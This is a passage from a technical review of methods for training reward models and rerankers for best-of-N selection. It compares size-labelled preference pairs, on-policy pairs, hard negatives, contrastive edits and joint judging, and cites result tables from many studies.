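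The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. The next stage of training usually uses the Tülu 3 preference dataset, which contains outputs from many strong models, ranked by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues instead used outputs from pairs of small models and labelled the larger model's output as preferred.

| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
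|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B outputs, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 preference dataset | 63.0 |

The best size-labelled data matched the Tülu 3 dataset, although the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same as the model being trained (57.5 against 57.2). Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o did not help. Size labels also matched judged data when Geng and colleagues trained a different model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues got much weaker results with single pairs, as described earlier, so this success depends on the setting.

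### The argument from logistic regression

To explain these results, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that divides points with a flat boundary through the origin. Each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one, θ*. A model is right 80% of the time at 36° from θ* and 50% of the time at 90°.

Two teachers, a stronger one (c) and a weaker one (r), label random points. Training raises the student's probability of giving c's label and lowers its probability of giving r's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all points, the update moves the student in the direction

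θ_c − θ_r

where both directions have length 1. Because c is closer to θ* than r is, this difference always points partly towards θ*. The rest of it reflects the teachers' errors. If α is the cosine of a model's angle to θ*, and α₀ is the student's, then the student improves at first when

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs to help.

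The same geometry shows why the student's existing ability matters. Suppose the three models' errors are at right angles to one another. The direction θ_c − θ_r is then about 77° from θ*, so a classifier that used it alone would be right only 57% of the time, less often than either teacher. A small step in that direction raises the student's accuracy from 80% to at most 80.2%. Further steps lower it, and with unlimited training it would fall towards 57%.

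A reranker's task differs somewhat from the student's. It starts from a pretrained language model but has to learn, from the size labels alone, how to turn that model's knowledge into a score. A signal that slightly improves a competent model may be a poor basis for judging outputs.

### Better models and better rankings

Still, an improved model is some evidence about ranking. Let w be the probability that the trained model gives an output, divided by the probability that it had before training. The average of w over the starting model's outputs is 1, so for any prompt

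average quality after training − average quality before = Cov(q, w)

where the covariance is over the starting model's own outputs. If training raises average quality, w must tend to be higher for the better of those outputs. DPO uses the logarithm of w, times a constant, as its score. Geng and colleagues' gains therefore suggest that size labels taught the trained model something about differences within one model.

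But this relationship can come almost entirely from outputs that the starting model rarely writes. In some of Geng and colleagues' pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model reasons step by step while the smaller model gives only an answer. Suppose a model reasons step by step 1% of the time, and is right 90% of the time when it does and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If training on such pairs made it reason step by step 99% of the time and changed nothing else, its accuracy would rise from 50.4% to 89.6%.

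The same preference for working would help very little if used to rerank samples from one model. Only 3.9% of four-sample sets from the starting model include a sample with working, so best-of-4 reaches 51.6% accuracy, while perfect selection would reach 94%. Nearly all of the trained model's samples show working, so the preference can't rank them either, and best-of-4 raises accuracy only from 89.6% to 90.0%.

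### Follow-up studies on reasoning

*Decomposing the Delta* extends Geng and colleagues' approach to reasoning models by training Nemotron-8B on 16,500 mathematics problems. Training it to prefer the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter model to those of a 3-billion-parameter one improved its mathematics about as much as training it to prefer correct to incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Labelling the outputs by model size did not require checking the answers.

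They then kept the 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected outputs and took the preferred ones from increasingly capable models. Results hardly changed in mathematics but improved steadily in science and programming.

Another of their experiments shows that a gain from DPO can reveal little about ranking. The researchers paired solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected outputs. Training on each combination raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was correct. A reranker that learned this reversed preference would choose wrong answers. The researchers conclude that much of what the model learned concerned the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

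In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven pairs of models with size labels, three on reasoning and four on answering questions with a search tool. All seven improved Qwen3-8B on average. The best reasoning pair, DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 72.5 to 77.2. An eighth pair, from the ZeroSearch family of search models, lowered its score on one benchmark by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two ZeroSearch models learned different skills because they trained on tasks of different difficulty.

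### Selectors that work on stronger models

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, provide more direct evidence that selection learned on one model's outputs can carry over to another's. They trained small models to read a problem and all its candidate solutions together, reason about them and name the best one. These selectors do the same job as a reranker, but without giving each candidate a separate score.

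The selectors and the model that generated their training candidates were all versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Each training example had between 2 and 16 candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded the selector for choosing a correct candidate. The labels came from a program that checked mathematical answers and from unit tests for code, so they did not depend on model size.

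The researchers then tested the selectors on sets of eight candidates from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table averages results from three mathematics competitions, with recovery calculated from the reported accuracies. The last column shows recovery on LiveCodeBench for a second selector, which was trained on code.

| Generator | One answer, maths | Perfect choice, maths | Recovery before training, maths | Recovery after training, maths | Recovery after training, code |
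|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 61.1% | 7% | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5% | 76.7% | 11% | 63% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 77.8% | 25% | 73% | 7% |

In mathematics, the selector worked at least as well on the stronger models' answers as on those it had trained on. This is encouraging because Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. The selector may succeed partly by identifying the answer that several candidates share, since choosing the most common answer recovers between 43% and 52%. The competitions are also small, so the differences between rows are uncertain.

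On coding problems, the selector recovered little of the possible gain on the stronger models' programs. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests give less reliable labels, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, and that comparing programs requires checking more kinds of detail.

These results support transfer from a weaker generator to a stronger one, at least in mathematics. But every training set came from a single model, and the selector had to find differences among that model's outputs, so the results do not support training on pairs from different models.

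### Conditions for transfer

Training across models is most likely to help when the faults that distinguish the smaller model also appear in some of the larger model's outputs. Evasive replies are one such fault in Kim and colleagues' examples. When asked about the moon, their 30-billion-parameter generator A listed ten facts, while the 13-billion-parameter generator replied "What would you like to know?" But generator A gave almost the same reply to a request for help with creating an online store, in a dialogue without selection. With selection, the reply described several services. A scorer that had learned to reject evasive replies from smaller models could reject them from generator A too.

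The larger model in a pair can also be worse than the smaller one in some respects. Geng and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted attempts to bypass its safety training less well than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (57.6% against 71.1%). After training on that pair, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Training on the Tülu 3 dataset also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the larger Qwen model's weaker resistance probably explains only part of the fall.

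Checking the labels matters because a difference in model size often doesn't correspond to a difference in correctness. Sun and colleagues compared their size labels with known answers and found that only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had exactly one correct output. Among those pairs, the size label was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for search questions, but only about two-thirds of the time for reasoning. So in 100 reasoning pairs, the label favours a correct answer over a wrong one in about 13 and a wrong answer over a correct one in about 7. A scorer can learn about clarity or style from the other 80, but not about which final answer is correct.

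It also matters which pairs a developer keeps after checking them. In the earlier example, the larger model is correct 60% of the time and the smaller one 32%, and headings appear in 70% of the larger model's outputs and 30% of the smaller one's, regardless of correctness. If the developer keeps only the pairs in which the larger model is right and the smaller one wrong, no labelling errors remain, but headings still predict the label 70% of the time because the larger model's output is always labelled as better. If the developer also keeps the pairs in which only the smaller model is right, and labels its output as better, this falls to 60%. ALMoST's filters only discarded pairs, so they could not balance out differences between the generators in this way.

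Some pairs of models produce outputs of more similar length. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred outputs were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so a scorer could not succeed just by rewarding length. Length was a stronger cue in most of Curci and colleagues' pairs, which may help explain their worse results, but scorers trained on their pairs without that cue also did poorly.

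Pooling several pairs of models is another way to balance the generators' habits, but it doesn't always help. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three reasoning datasets together, it scored 74.9, close to the average of 75.1 from training on each dataset separately. Training separately and then merging the learned changes raised the score to 79.3. Merging may have worked better because each pair taught a different skill, but the scores don't show whether the merged model relied less on the generators' habits.

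Finally, the outputs have to differ enough in quality, both in training and in use. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the outputs from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's outputs to those of the 14- or 32-billion one made the trained model worse. *Olmo 3* reports a similar problem with pairs ranked by a language model. Using better generators brought no improvement, probably because the preferred and rejected outputs were both too good. Deliberately making the rejected outputs worse did bring an improvement.

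ALMoST's candidates probably differed a great deal. Generator A had not been trained to follow instructions and had only three example conversations in its prompt, and Kim and colleagues sampled its replies at a temperature of 1. Its four replies could include both a full answer and an evasion. A current chat model seldom makes such obvious mistakes on an ordinary question, so a scorer that learned only to avoid them would help much less.

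## How to train a scorer for one model's candidates

The most direct way to prepare a reranker for best-of-N is to train it on the same kind of choice, between better and worse outputs of one model. The experiments below tested what each method added to ordinary reward models, search rerankers or generators. None started with a scorer trained on size labels.

### Pairs from the model itself

Researchers call training data on-policy when it comes from the model whose outputs the scorer will judge. If both outputs in a pair come from that model, the scorer can't predict the label by recognizing which model wrote each one. Headings then predict the label only if the better outputs have them more often than the worse ones.

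Someone has to judge the quality of answers drawn from a single model, and in many pairs both answers will be correct or both will be wrong. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, only 9.5% of its pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. Drawing 16 answers to that problem would produce at least one of each 56% of the time.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used one reward model to label training data for the next, so they needed fewer human labels. They trained the first model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each new post, their generator produced 64 summaries, and the first model picked the best and the worst to form a training pair. A knockout tournament finds both in 94 comparisons, instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair. They then trained a second reward model on an equal mixture of human comparisons and these new pairs.

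Pairing the best and worst samples makes the labels more reliable. Suppose the first model's predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, and in some possible pair of outputs, one is certain to win. Pace and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the label on the best–worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The table compares this choice of pairs with two others. The win rate is how often the best of 64 summaries beats a single summary, according to a separate model trained on other human comparisons.

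| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With random pairs added | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best–random pairs added | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best–worst pairs added | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The random pairs came from the right generator but did not help, probably because the first model mislabelled too many of them. The best–random pairs made the scorer less accurate on human comparisons but better at selection. The generator would rarely write most of the summaries in the human comparisons, so accuracy on those comparisons was an imperfect guide to best-of-N performance.

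One test used starting data similar to size labels. Another language model wrote summaries under contrasting instructions, such as to be accurate or inaccurate, and the label recorded only which instruction it received. West-of-N improved a reward model trained on those pairs too, although gains were generally smaller when the initial reward model was less accurate. A size-trained scorer could be a much worse starting point. In the example where it ranks the wrong output D highest, it would pick D as the best sample, and the next scorer would be trained to make the same mistake.

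Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether it matters which model wrote the training answers in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, each on answers from a different model, to reason about an answer to a mathematics problem and then judge whether it was correct. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average score on five mathematics competitions.

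| Judge | Score after training |
|---|---|
| None (score before training) | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B without judge training | 41.9 |
| Trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 |
| Trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
| Trained on answers from Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 |

Each trained judge became more accurate on new answers from the model it had trained on, but only the on-policy judge did better than the untrained one. It led by 1.5 points, which would fall to 0.3 without one of the five competitions, so the benefit is uncertain. The method also needs a capable judge. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own answers, the score was 37.8, compared with 38.8 without judge training. Training the larger judge took 18,774 labelled answers and 128 high-end GPUs.

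### How far apart the outputs should be

The density ratio helps explain why best-of-N pairs can teach quality. Suppose the preferred output is the best of N samples from a model, and the rejected output is a separate sample from the same model. As with size labels, the ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities. But these two sources differ only in that one has gone through selection for quality. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the ideal score therefore ranks outputs correctly, assuming that whoever picks the best sample makes no mistakes. For an output that is better than a fraction F of the model's outputs, the score is approximately

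(N − 1) log F + constant

The ideal scores of an output at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 50th differ by 0.59 if N is 2 and by 8.8 if N is 16. When the two are paired in training, the label favours the better one 64% of the time with N = 2 and over 99.9% of the time with N = 16.

If each training pair consists of the best and worst of N samples, a larger N makes each label more informative but narrows the range of comparisons. Both samples are in the top quarter of the model's outputs in about 6% of pairs when N = 2, and in practically none when N = 16. A reranker often has to choose between two good candidates, and a scorer trained with a large N has to infer their order from comparisons with much worse outputs.

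In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, N = 2 eventually became more accurate than N = 8 as the number of pairs grew, by up to ten points with 131,072 pairs. They found no such reversal when an existing reward model ranked real answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated answers. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. However, they count picking the best of 16 answers as one label. A person who can only compare two answers at a time would need 15 comparisons for each choice, or 30,720 in total, compared with 8,192 for N = 2.

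The pool of samples also matters, because a larger N separates two outputs faster if more of the model's samples fall between them in quality. When Pukdee and colleagues gave more weight to the highest-scoring answers to grade-school math problems, fewer samples fell between plausible wrong answers and correct ones, and the reward model became less accurate.

Very wide gaps can also cause problems. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew up to 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train the generator to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Drawing more answers did not steadily improve the models, and it made some worse. The researchers then chose the answers in each pair by how far their scores were from the average. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 after training on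 three kinds of pair.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Lowest score | about 45% |
| Two standard deviations above average | Two standard deviations below | 48.2% |
| Two standard deviations above average | One standard deviation above | 34.6% |

Training on the highest–lowest pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. Pace and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 64 samples, but they were training a scorer instead of a generator. Training on pairs with close scores worked badly in both studies, but a reward model had supplied the labels, so the labels may have been more of a problem than the closeness.

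### Hard negatives

Document search offers evidence on close candidates whose labels don't come from a reward model. A fast program called a retriever finds perhaps 100 documents for a query, and a slower reranker reorders them. Developers train the reranker on a relevant document and several irrelevant ones, called negatives. Negatives that the retriever ranked highly are called hard negatives.

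In *Rethink Training of BERT Rerankers in Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline*, Gao, Dai and Callan (2021) trained rerankers on negatives from one retriever and tested them on candidates from another. BM25 is a classic retriever that matches words, and HDCT is a stronger one that uses a language model to weight them. In the table, a score of 100 would mean the relevant document always came first.

| Loss | Negatives from | BM25 candidates | HDCT candidates |
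|---|---|---|---|
| Each document separately | BM25 | 36.97 | 28.98 |
| Each document separately | HDCT | 35.80 | 40.84 |
| Contrastive | BM25 | 39.66 | 40.78 |
| Contrastive | HDCT | 38.10 | 43.38 |

With the separate loss, the reranker trained on BM25's candidates scored eight points lower when it was given candidates from HDCT, a better retriever. Gao and colleagues explain that a better retriever's mistakes share more features with the relevant document, so they are harder to recognise. Training on HDCT's mistakes raised the score on HDCT's candidates by almost twelve points and lowered the score on BM25's by only about one.

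The contrastive loss compares the relevant document with several negatives at once:

loss = −log [ exp(score of relevant document) / sum of exp(score) over all documents in the group ]

With one negative, the contrastive loss is the Bradley–Terry loss that most reward models use, so the contrastive rows are more relevant to reward models. In those rows, using the right negatives added only 2.6 points on HDCT's candidates.

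Researchers still use hard negatives. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Multi-stage Fine-tuning for Cross-encoder Re-rankers* (2025) compares training on them with training a reranker to copy a stronger one, and notes that the contrastive loss treats every document as either relevant or irrelevant. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a reranker that matches claims to scientific papers, with some negatives drawn from the same cluster of similar papers as the correct one.

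For best-of-N, a hard negative would be a wrong output that the current scorer ranks above a correct one from the same generator. In the first four-output example, this is D, the larger model's most common mistake. Pairs that label A as better than D would teach the scorer the ranking that the size labels got wrong.

### Edits that change one property

Two samples from one model can differ in dozens of ways, and the preference label doesn't show which difference matters. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4-turbo improve answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible. They used each revision as the preferred output and the original as the rejected one. In one example, Llama counted two Parisian restaurants in a table, and the revision corrected this to three.

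For comparison, they also built a dataset much like size-labelled data, in which GPT-4-turbo wrote its own answer and that answer always won. The two outputs in a pair shared 24% of their words in that dataset, 43% in the revised pairs, and 39% when both were sampled from Llama. Sampling both outputs from one model therefore already removes most of the excess variation. Of the four datasets they tried, the revised pairs produced the strongest model. Training on those pairs with a modified version of DPO raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a general benchmark, by 7.65 points.

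A reranker trained on these revisions could still learn a shortcut, because GPT-4-turbo had edited every preferred output and no rejected one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a language model to improve some answers and worsen others in one respect, such as factual accuracy. If the two kinds of edit are equally common, traces of the editor do not predict the label.

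They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie. The training target is a probability of 0.5, which the scorer can meet only by giving both answers the same score. This penalises a scorer that rewards headings regardless of the question. They keep only the new pairs on which an earlier reward model was unsure or wrong, much as search developers choose hard negatives. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points and also improved best-of-N selection, including with larger numbers of candidates.

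Each edit requires a call to a capable language model and a check that the edit changed the right thing. Edits also cover only the faults someone thought to introduce, as with IsoVRBench's edited videos, and these may differ from the mistakes a generator makes.

### Judging candidates together

A conventional reward model scores each candidate without seeing the others. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, put all the candidates into one input and used the contrastive loss to train a model to score them together. Each candidate's score can depend on the candidates before it, so they shuffled the candidates during training to prevent position bias.

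On six benchmarks of answers about images and videos, joint scoring raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% with one underlying model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. The candidates in the researchers' own two benchmarks came from different models, so their reinforcement learning test, in which the scorer judged sets of four answers from the same model, is closer to best-of-N. In that test, joint scoring raised the model's win rate on open-ended questions by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for separate scoring. With four candidates, joint scoring was also up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring, because the scorer processed each video only once.

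*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reasons in words about two answers and then names the better one. The judge compares answers from the model being trained, and each answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. The model trained this way scored 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.2% for one trained with a conventional reward model built from the same preferences. An earlier method, which uses the judge's probability of preferring an answer to one reference answer as the reward, gave 35.8%.

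The best result, 41.3%, came from comparing each candidate with a fixed set of reference answers and taking the majority of eight verdicts for each comparison, so part of that gain came from extra computation. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for 8 candidates and 120 for 16. Using reference answers takes fewer comparisons only if there are fewer than about half as many references as candidates. Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues resolve cycles by dropping the verdicts with the weakest majorities.

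In Landesberg's small tests, pairwise judging helped with two candidates but not with four, so the benefit is worth checking for each use. Joint judging also does not correct bad labels, including labels based on model size.

### Limits of labels and data

Close pairs are the most relevant to selection but the hardest to label. If annotators are right about a close pair 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, it takes a majority vote of 17 annotators to be right 80% of the time. Discarding close pairs doesn't always help, though. Pace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which removing the human comparisons with less certain labels made a reward model worse, and they suggest that close pairs may still be useful when people label them.

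Automatic checking avoids this problem, but it works only in some domains, and even in mathematics, an answer that is a formula or a matrix can be hard to check. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and human labels matched o3's judgments on 94% of them. A small model trained as a checker matched the human labels on 83%. But when the researchers used it to reward a 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 13.3 to 9.5. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, which matched the human labels on 95%, the score rose to 31.8.

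On-policy data also go out of date. In best-of-N, this happens when a developer replaces the generator or changes its prompt, but in reinforcement learning the generator changes throughout training. Pace and colleagues repeated their procedure with new samples after reinforcement learning, and selection improved again, although the accuracy gain on the old human comparisons shrank.

### Which change addresses which cause

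| Cause of poor selection | Change to training | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The label records the generator | Same-model pairs with quality labels | The labeller may favour certain styles |
| Style happens to go with quality in the training pairs | Edits in both directions, and tied pairs | Real mistakes may not resemble the edits |
| Training contains few of the generator's convincing mistakes | Hard negatives from its own samples | The labeller may miss the same mistakes |
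| Labels on close pairs are unreliable | Wider gaps, or several votes per pair | Wider gaps leave few comparisons between good outputs |
| Separate scores miss small differences | Joint or pairwise judging | Large sets need many comparisons or long inputs |
| The generator has changed | New samples and labels | The cost recurs with each change |

Pooling candidates from many generators weakens the first cause but does not remove it. If the reranker was trained on size labels, replacing them has to come before any of the other changes.
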